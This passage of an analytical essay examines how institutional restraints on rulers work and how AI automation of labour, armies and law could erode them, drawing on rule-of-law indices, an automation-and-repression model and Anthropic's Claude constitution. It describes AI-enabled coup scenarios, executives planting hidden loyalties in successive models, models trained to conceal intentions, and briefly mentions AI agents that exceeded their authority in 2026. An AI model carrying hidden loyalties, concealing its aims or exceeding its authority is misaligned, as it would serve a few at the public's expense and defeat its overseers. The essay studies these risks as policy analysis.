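The comparison is uneven because murder is a crime and most campaign spending is legal. California had no law against outspending an opponent, so the case there doesn't show such a law failing. A fairer test would compare murder with bribery or illegal campaign funding, which these cases hardly cover. Rich people also have reasons to support a ban on violence, since they could be its victims, but few of them would gain from a ban on lobbying.

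### How long penalties took

A delay in punishment matters when it is long enough to weaken the threat. Yoon's first final sentence, for lesser offences, came 19 months after he declared martial law (Los Angeles Times, *South Korea’s Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, 2026). That is quick compared with the other cases. The courts also punished people below him. Four former military and police officials received between 3 and 18 years in prison on the day he was sentenced to life (Regan, Seo and Bae, *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol handed life sentence*, 2026).

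Two restraints in the table worked without a penalty being imposed first. Companies owe the minimum tax every year whether or not anyone proves wrongdoing, and the vote in Seoul ended martial law before a court had punished anyone.

Those who refused, such as the government lawyer Erez Reuveni and Anthropic, often suffered much sooner than those who did the harm. A president can punish a subordinate or a supplier with a single order, while a court has to hear evidence and appeals. Those safeguards exist for good reason, and a faster trial of Yoon might have been less fair.

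One quick response judges have is to stop trusting the government. American courts normally presume that officials have acted properly (the "presumption of regularity"). *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation (5th edition)* (Goodman, Watt and Morganstein-Foley, 2026) documents the conduct that has led courts to withdraw this presumption. A government lawyer who has lost a judge's trust may have to prove statements that the judge would once have accepted.

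### Workers, officials and rivals

Only some of the restraints depended on large numbers of people refusing to work or fight. Russians who will not enlist have made the war more expensive without ending it. Oil strikes helped bring down the shah of Iran but failed to remove Chávez in Venezuela. In Urabá, paramilitary murders made it dangerous for banana workers to organise. Mass refusal can overturn a government, but it is hard to organise and a ruler can often prepare for it.

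Other restraints needed only a few officials, lawmakers or judges. These include the stalled orders in Seoul, the tariff ruling, the prosecutors' resignations and the Florida verdict against Chiquita. A small group can act within hours, as the Korean officers did, and its members may not have to persuade thousands of strangers to join them. But a government can often replace them, as happened when prosecutors refused to drop the charges against Eric Adams.

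The other restraints came from rivals with power of their own. Ukraine had an army, Russian firms could retaliate with gunmen of their own, and before the oil money arrived, Kuwait's merchants could take their business to Bahrain. Governments that collect the minimum tax are rivals of the countries that would otherwise attract the profits. Rivals are often the hardest restraint to remove, because the people or governments they restrain cannot dismiss them. But rivals mostly protect themselves, so the families of murdered banana workers gained nothing from Chiquita's having competitors.

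The groups overlap. Ukraine can resist only because its people fight, and a judge needs officials to release a prisoner. Regan and colleagues reported that in Seoul, citizens and parliamentary staff barricaded the entrances alongside the lawmakers. A restraint that seems to come from one judge or one rival may therefore depend on many people's work, which makes it harder to say which restraints AI would leave in place.

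### What seven cases cannot show

In all seven cases, somebody did harm or tried to. When a restraint works perfectly, there is no attempt to study. Suppose 100 presidents would like to rule by decree. Ninety never try because they expect the army to refuse. Ten try, and five succeed. A researcher who looks only at the attempts will conclude that restraints fail half the time, although they failed with only five of the 100 presidents. No South Korean president declared martial law in the four decades before Yoon, and nobody knows how many wanted to.

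The selection of cases can also make restraints look stronger than they are, because it can miss failures such as a bribe that nobody discovers or a protest that never forms because police arrested every organiser in advance. South Korea and the United States have courts and newspapers that expose a great deal, so their failures are easier to find than those of a closed dictatorship.

The cases are not independent. The change of US president in January 2025 affected at least four of them, through the lawsuits, the tax exemption, the American votes on Ukraine and the dispute with Anthropic. With only nine rows, several explanations can fit equally well. South Korea differs from Iran in its courts, army, wealth and alliances, so comparing the two cannot show how much each difference mattered.

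### Two broad measures

Surveys covering most of the world's countries avoid some of these problems because they do not start from an incident. The World Justice Project (WJP), an independent group based in the United States, scores 143 countries from 0 to 1 on the rule of law. The score covers eight factors, including limits on government power, corruption, fundamental rights, and civil and criminal justice. The 2026 scores draw on more than 215,000 household surveys and 3,400 surveys of lawyers and other experts, according to The Straits Times' *S'pore rises to 14th spot in global rule of law ranking* (2026).

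Denmark came first in the 2026 WJP Rule of Law Index with a score of 0.90, and Venezuela came last with 0.26. Norway, which is rich in oil like Venezuela, came second with 0.89. The rule of law declined in 62% of countries and improved in 38%, the ninth year in a row with more declines than improvements (Bianet's *Turkey ranks 117th out of 143 countries* (2026)). The United States ranked 30th, China 92nd and Russia 121st, according to The Indian Express's *WJP Rule of Law Index 2026* (2026). Russia's score fell by 4.9% in the previous edition, among the largest declines (World Justice Project (2025)).

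Most of these movements are small. Curierul Național's *România se clasează pe locul 45 din 143* (2026) reports that Poland had the largest improvement in the world over three years, a gain of only 4.22%. The WJP also announced that over 86% of countries had suffered a sustained five-year decline in at least one of three safeguards: limits on government power, open government and fundamental rights. This is weak evidence of a general collapse, because many countries would show a fall in at least one of the three by chance. The share would be 87.5% if each safeguard were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others. The true chance figure would be lower, because the three probably move together and the WJP counted only sustained declines. The WJP's finding that courts' ability to limit governments weakened in 63% of countries is more useful, because it concerns a single measure.

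Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, concentrates on political systems. More than 4,200 scholars and other experts help it measure over 600 features of government. Its main index, which also runs from 0 to 1, combines free elections, free expression, civil liberties, and checks by courts and parliament. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, and finds 44 countries becoming more autocratic and 18 becoming more democratic.

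Their best-known claim, that democracy is back to its 1978 level, uses an average weighted by population, so India and the United States count heavily. If every country counts equally, the average is back to its 1995 level, 10% below its 2012 peak.

The American score fell by 24% in one year, and the country dropped from 20th to 51st place. The largest fall was in the legislature's power to constrain the president, from 0.86 to 0.61, while the score for the courts fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. If the experts are right, the courts, where the lawsuits against Trump are heard, held up much better than Congress, which appears in few of those lawsuits. Part of the evidence is that in 2025 Trump signed 225 executive orders while Congress passed 49 laws, almost all of them on minor matters.

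V-Dem also asks experts how likely the legislature would be to investigate officials who broke the law. Experts can answer even if no official has broken the law, so the index can capture some of the deterrence that case studies miss. But their answers are judgements, and critics have focused on this.

In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng looked for a worldwide decline in democracy using facts that need little judgement, and found hardly any. Governing parties had lost elections at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached the end of their last permitted term 234 times. They made a serious attempt to stay 60 times and succeeded 34 times, with no clear trend. The number of journalists in jail had risen, but the number killed for their work had fallen. Little and Meng suggest that experts who keep reading about threats to democracy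 may have started to rate countries more harshly. V-Dem adjusts for some experts being stricter than others, but its method assumes that each expert's standards stay the same over time.

Their data end around 2021 and mostly concern elections. A government can weaken courts or frighten critics and still lose an election later. Little and Meng accept that leaders may have turned to subtler methods. In their later reply to critics, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, they allow that both explanations may be partly true.

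Researchers connected with V-Dem tested the charge of pessimism on 334 of its own experts (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025, *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*). Of these experts, 88% said that democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. About half, chosen at random, answered that question before rating the trend in their own country. On a scale from 0 to 1, where a lower number means a steeper decline, they gave their country an average of 0.31, compared with 0.35 from the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. The same question did make experts significantly gloomier about trends in local restaurants, which they rated 0.63 instead of 0.71.

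Marquardt and colleagues take this as a sign that experts can keep their views of the world separate from their views of a country they know well. The experiment is too small to confirm this, because its margin of error allows for an effect on democracy as large as the one on restaurants. Changing the order of two questions is also a much weaker influence than years of alarming news.

The indices are more dependable for comparing countries than for tracking changes over time. *Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave* (2024), which sympathises with the critics, accepts that V-Dem's scores mostly get a country's level of democracy right. The indices are strong evidence that a Danish minister faces tighter limits than a Venezuelan one, but much weaker evidence that limits worldwide have weakened by a tenth since 2012. Neither index measures restraints between states, so they cannot be used to judge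 the ban on war or the minimum tax.

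## What would change if AI did the work

A Danish minister faces tighter limits than a Venezuelan one, but both need people to pay taxes, guard prisons and process paperwork. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that this need has kept governments roughly in line with what their people want, and that AI could remove it. They describe a gradual change rather than a sudden takeover by machines. Companies and governments would replace people task by task because machines were cheaper or better at each one, and nobody would have to intend the result.

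People influence a government openly when they vote, sue or march. They also influence it by being needed, since a government that ruins its taxpayers and soldiers loses its revenue and its army. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

### Taxes, soldiers and officials

A government that depends on taxes from work has a reason to keep people healthy, educated and employed. The sociologist Charles Tilly traced the growth of more inclusive states to rulers' need for taxes, labour and soldiers, and Kulveit and colleagues build on his account. If AI systems produced most of a country's output, most tax would have to come from the profits of the systems' owners, and a data centre might bring in more revenue than a school. The government could still afford to build schools, but it would have one less reason to do so.

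Some writers call this prospect the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse" of oil states. Like an oil field, an advanced AI system costs a great deal to develop, belongs to a few owners and then earns money without much help from the public. AI could be worse than oil in some respects. Oil runs out, which gives a ruler some reason to prepare his people for other work, and he still has to pay human soldiers and clerks. But the comparison fits only the few countries that will own leading AI companies. The rest will be more like countries that import oil, and their governments will still need something at home to tax.

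If a government treats the people its soldiers come from too badly, the army may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. A soldier or a whole unit can also refuse a particular order. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken both restraints by automating much of the army and police. They also think a government with advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it before it put any pressure on the state. Soldiers would then have no chance to refuse an order to fire on protesters.

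The law depends on people too, because officials and judges decide how to apply it. If AI systems drafted laws, interpreted them and advised on judgments, fewer people would have that discretion, and the rules might become too complicated for citizens to follow without AI of their own. This is the most speculative part of the argument. The case against New York's mayor is a more immediate example of this dependence. Prosecutors refused to drop the charges, and the Justice Department needed four days to find a lawyer who would sign the request to dismiss them. Software can draft such a request in minutes, but the courts require the signature of a lawyer who can lose the right to practise. Rules that require a human signature may therefore matter more as AI takes over the rest of the work.

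These arguments show that a government would lose some of its reasons to look after people, but not that it would stop. Kuwait's rulers have paid their citizens well for decades without needing their work, partly because those citizens could cause trouble. That reason would also weaken if machines could deal with the trouble.

### AI loyal to one leader

*The Logic of Political Survival* argues that even a dictator has to keep a winning coalition, though it may contain only ten people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could reduce that number to almost zero. A leader has to keep earning the loyalty of human staff, but an AI workforce could be loyal to him alone from the start. After using it to seize power, he could also replace the human allies who had helped him.

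In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army unknowingly buys robots, some of which would obey illegal orders from the president. Tension with a rival power is rising, so the army hurries to buy robots trained to follow both the law and the president, and nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. The president would not need to control the whole army to stage a coup, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions that could keep the others from intervening.

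The threat could also come from a company. An executive whose AI systems do most of the research could tell them to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next model, which would pass it on to later ones. Some of these models might end up in weapons after passing the army's tests. Researchers have already trained models to hide their intentions, but in 2025 Forethought described such deception as basic and easy to discover.

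All of this requires AI far beyond the systems of 2025, including robots that can fully replace soldiers. Until machines can also repair the robots, supply them and keep the electricity on, a leader with a robot army would depend on mechanics and engineers, who would be fewer than the soldiers had been but harder to replace quickly.

### A model of automation and repression

A government that no longer needed its workers could still pay them off instead of using force. Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026) model that choice mathematically in *Automation and Repression*.

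The model has capitalists, who own machines, and workers, who live on wages. Either a machine or a worker can do any task in the economy, and firms automate a task when a machine is cheaper. This makes total output as large as possible. Less automation would raise total wages, and more would raise total profits.

Some of the workers then get a chance to revolt. A worker who stays at home keeps his wage, w. If he joins a revolt and it succeeds, he gains a reward, b, and if it fails he gets nothing. The revolt succeeds if enough workers join, but nobody knows exactly how many that is. Each worker has only a rough impression of how strong the government is, and he has to guess what the others will do. A worker who is exactly undecided considers every turnout equally likely, from nobody to everybody. Leaving aside other costs of revolt, this leads to a simple formula:

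chance that the government survives = w / b

The reward is larger when there are more profits to seize. Acemoglu and colleagues set it equal to capital income per worker multiplied by a constant, β, which measures how strong the threat of revolt is. The formula then becomes

chance that the government survives = labour income / (β × capital income).

Suppose β is 2 and national income is 100. If workers earn 60 and owners 40, the government has a 75% chance of surviving. If automation reverses those shares, the chance falls to 33%.

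No single firm takes this into account, because its own machines hardly affect the risk. A government acting for all the owners would. The owners can expect 75% of 40, or 30, before the change and a third of 60, or 20, afterwards, so they would gain from limiting automation. If the government has no other tool, it chooses the level of automation that makes total wages highest, although it cares only about profits. Acemoglu and colleagues mention Elizabeth I of England, who told the inventor of a knitting machine that it would ruin her poor subjects by taking away their work.

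The government can make more automation safe for the owners in two ways. It can redistribute, by taxing income and spending the money on public services that workers lose if they revolt, or it can repress, which costs a fixed share of national output and reduces the chance of a successful revolt to a small constant. The following table applies the paper's formulas to invented figures: national income is 100, β is 4, workers value public services at three times their cost, and repression costs 20 and leaves a 5% chance of a successful revolt.

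| | Workers earn 60, owners 40 | Workers earn 20, owners 80 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tax rate that is best for owners under redistribution | 37.5% | 46% |
| Chance of survival under redistribution | 94% | 47% |
| Owners' expected income under redistribution | 23 | 20 |
| Owners' expected income under repression | 19 | 57 |

The owners do better with redistribution when most income goes to workers, but much better with repression when most income goes to the owners. Repression costs 20 in both cases, which is half of the owners' income when they receive 40 but only a quarter when they receive 80. Redistribution becomes more expensive as wages shrink, because public services have to replace wages as people's reason not to revolt.

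Repression also encourages automation. A government that redistributes still has to hold automation back, since lower wages make a revolt more likely, but one that represses can let machines take over more tasks. This automation lowers the workers' share of income and makes redistribution even less attractive. The paper's main result is that automation and repression reinforce each other.

Owners still prefer redistribution to repression when the threat of revolt is weak, because a little redistribution is enough to prevent it. They also prefer it in a country with little capital, where repression would consume most of their income. But capital accumulates, so a country can begin with redistribution and switch to repression once it has enough machines. Acemoglu and colleagues also tried letting firms invent new tasks for people to do, as modern firms often have. This did not change the point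 at which owners begin to prefer repression.

The exception for weak threats is narrow. As wages approach zero, redistribution in the model takes half of the owners' income, so repression is eventually the cheaper option unless it costs roughly half of the country's output. The paper's charts assume it costs 40–80% of output, far more than governments spend on soldiers and police in peacetime. With a realistic cost, repression would almost always end up cheaper. However, the model leaves out threats so weak that redistribution could remove them completely, and many stable countries may face only threats like these.

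Democracies are at risk for a similar reason. Workers in the model are the majority, and they vote for the highest tax the government can collect. Suppose that is 30%, and that overthrowing democracy and repressing the workers costs 20% of output and fails 5% of the time. Once owners receive nearly all income, they keep 70% of it under democracy and can expect 76% after a coup, so they support the coup. If the government could collect only 20%, they would keep 80% under democracy and would not support a coup. In the model, then, high taxes on AI profits give the rich a reason to end democracy, which is a problem for anyone who hopes such taxes will hold a society together.

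### What the model assumes

The result depends most on assuming that repression costs the same share of output and works equally well however poor and angry the workers are. If desperate people were harder to control, the cost of repression would rise with automation too, and the owners might prefer to redistribute.

The model also treats the owners as a single group that can organise a coup without the difficulty workers have in coordinating a revolt. This is partly realistic, since a few billionaires can agree more easily than a million workers, but rich people often disagree about what they want from a government. The model has no courts, and its workers keep working as before under repression, whereas Iran's oil workers went on strike in 1978 while the shah still had an army.

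The model also has no soldiers who might refuse orders. The government buys repression at a fixed price, so automating ordinary work is enough to produce the result, even without armed robots. Acemoglu and colleagues add that AI may also make repression cheaper, which would strengthen their conclusion.

They call for evidence on how automation affects politics. In the history they cite, governments facing similar anger responded differently, for reasons the model may not include. Mexico's government used force when miners feared losing their jobs to machines. American authorities looked for ways to compensate miners after the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943, and Brazil combined force with redistribution during land protests in the 1990s.

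### The ruler's choice again

The ruler in the earlier invented example had to worry about soldiers. He would lose 30 by conceding an elected parliament and 40 through repression, so he conceded. Now suppose he can buy reliable automated forces for the 5 he would have spent on extra pay, or that machines can keep the economy running through a strike.

| | People do the work | Automated forces | Automated production | Both |
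| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extra pay, or machines | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Lost output | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Risk of defection | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Cost of repression | 40 | 20 | 25 | 5 |

Conceding still costs 30, so he now represses in all three automated cases. Far less than full automation would be enough. If machines cut both the lost output and the risk of defection by 30%, repression would cost 29.5, slightly less than conceding.

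Other numbers reverse this result. If automated forces cost 20 instead of 5, repression costs 35 and he concedes. He also concedes if there is a 15% risk that someone hacks the machines or that their supplier switches them off. But if machines also run the economy, the higher cost of forces or the 15% risk alone raises the cost of repression only to 20, and he represses. He concedes only if he faces both, which raises the cost to 35.

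AI might also reduce how much a ruler loses by conceding. If it made the country so rich that he lost only 4 by sharing power, he would concede even with everything automated. The loss might be that small for a ruler who mainly wants to live well and die peacefully, but it would not be for one who wants to decide everything himself, however rich he became.

### Reasons the restraints might hold

Institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. Oil money has seldom destroyed a democracy that was already well established, and a country with honest courts and a free press might handle AI profits as Norway handled its oil. But most of these oil-producing democracies kept taxing wages, and all of them kept human soldiers and officials. In Weingast's account, a ruler respects a constitutional limit because breaking it would lose him the support of people he needs. If he no longer needs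 them, he has less to lose by breaking the limit, even if the constitution stays the same. That change could still take decades, which would give legislatures time to write rules for AI while they can still enforce them.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, the state and public opinion can't be relied on to keep one another in check, because influence between them can do harm as easily as good. For decades, the tobacco industry used its money to shape laws and public attitudes. Using one institution to repair another can also create a new dependence. If the state supports everyone who has lost their wages, people who once paid for the government will live on its payments, giving it a new way to pressure them.

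People could still vote, and voters would greatly outnumber the owners of AI companies. AI money does not always win elections either. In 2026 the side with more of it lost in New York and South Carolina. Kulveit and colleagues worry that elections would continue but decide less, because politicians would rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and even what the law is. A greater danger is that no one may be able to make the loser of an election leave. When police returned to arrest South Korea's President Yoon in January 2025, most of his guards stood aside, which machines built to protect him might not have done.

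Rich owners and companies also restrain one another. Someone who owns data centres has good reason to fear a president who can seize them, as the Russian state seized the main assets of Yukos. The automation model treats all owners as one group, which may be its largest omission. But Forethought expects the number of leading AI developers to shrink, because costs are rising and the first company to automate its own research could pull far ahead. Owners who restrain one another may also protect only themselves. The English settlement of 1689 secured property against the king, yet most Englishmen could not vote for almost two centuries afterwards.

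AI could also help people who use the law against the government. An immigration detainee needs someone to write his petition, and an AI system could draft it for very little money. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties and building tools that help groups make decisions together. The government would have the same tools, though. Detainees' petitions have forced the Justice Department to take lawyers off other cases, and AI that answered the petitions would let those lawyers return to them. It might also read every release order on time, which overworked lawyers have failed to do. Detainees could therefore gain from AI in court even as it made the detention policy cheaper to run.

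### How much work still needs people

These dangers remain distant if AI cannot do most of the work. Kulveit and colleagues put the labour share in the United States at about 60% and describe it as stable for over a century. However, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure for businesses outside farming has drifted down since about 2000. Most of that fall came before companies had AI that could replace an office worker, so it is weak evidence of AI's effect on the labour share.

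A stable labour share would offer little reassurance anyway. Kulveit and colleagues show a simplified projection, based on earlier economic simulations, in which wages rise as machines take over the first tasks and collapse only when machines have taken over nearly all of them. A government that waited for wages to fall might have little time left to act.

*AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026), a preprint, finds that models differ widely in their forecasts of which occupations are most vulnerable to AI. It also finds that AI's need for computing power has already concentrated capital and given technology companies a stronger interest in influencing their regulators. This can weaken formal restraints on those companies even before AI replaces any workers.

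AI is further behind at physical work. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1, but robots would need to improve a great deal to match people at every task. Armies still need people to hold ground, as Russia's search for recruits shows.

Watching a population is easier than holding territory. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja et al., 2023) found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that the purchases reduced later protests. Police still had to make the arrests, but cameras helped them decide whom to arrest.

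von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams*, reviewed the explanations that scholars have given for the rise and survival of democracy and asked which of them AI would undermine. He concluded that the automation of work and rising inequality threaten democracies most, while automated armies and cheaper repression contribute. A review of this kind cannot test a forecast, but its conclusion fits the automation model, in which the loss of wages is enough to make repression attractive.

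### Machines that refuse

If machines replace the soldiers and clerks who might refuse an order, developers could try to make the machines refuse instead. Anthropic adopted this idea in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, which describes how it wants the model to behave. People who seized power illegitimately have always needed others to cooperate. Anthropic asks Claude to see itself as one of those "many hands" and to refuse to help with such an attempt, even if Anthropic makes the request, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

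*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, makes the related proposal that developers design AI agents to refuse to break important laws, even when the people they work for tell them to. The paper treats this as especially important for agents that work for a government, since officials could otherwise order them to break the law and count on them to obey.

In some ways such a refusal could be more dependable than a soldier's. A machine has no family to threaten and no pension to lose. A thousand drones running the same model would also probably all refuse together, without having to coordinate. But this uniformity also makes it more likely that none of them refuses. Suppose a ruler needs 100 officers, each of whom has a 5% chance of refusing independently of the others. The chance that at least one refuses is more than 99%. If he instead needs 100 copies of a model that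 has a 5% chance of refusing, and they all decide alike, the chance that any of them refuses is still 5%.

It is also hard to specify when a machine should refuse. Had Yoon sent robots to the National Assembly, the vote at 1.02 a.m. would have given them a clear sign to withdraw. Before that, they would have had a formal decree from the president, which the Constitutional Court took four months to rule on. The officers could stall without settling the legal question. A robot that obeyed promptly unless an order was plainly illegal might have cleared the chamber by one o'clock. Engineers could make robots wait whenever the law was in dispute, but in a real war the delay might get people killed. Forethought expects commanders to be reluctant to trust AI with such judgments.

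A built-in refusal also lasts only as long as whoever controls the training wants it to. Anthropic's constitution covers its general models but not all of its specialised ones. In it, the company also asks Claude not to resist its legitimate corrections, because a model with mistaken values would otherwise be very hard to fix. Training can also fail, as it did with the agents that exceeded their authority in 2026.

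The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic raised a different objection, that a private company should not decide which orders a government can carry out. Voters did not choose Anthropic's staff and cannot dismiss them. In a conscript army, the soldiers who might refuse an order at least come from the whole population, whereas a few employees in San Francisco write the rules for every copy of Claude. But if the president's officials write the rules meant to restrain the president, the president can loosen them.

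A legislature could set the limits instead and apply them to every supplier, so a government could not switch to a more obedient model, as the Defense Department did. Forethought recommends that governments also buy military AI from several companies and never let one person direct enough of it to stage a coup. Someone would still have to inspect the models and report any that broke the rules. If the president could dismiss the inspectors, they would be in the same position as Erez Reuveni, the government lawyer who lost his job after telling a judge the truth.
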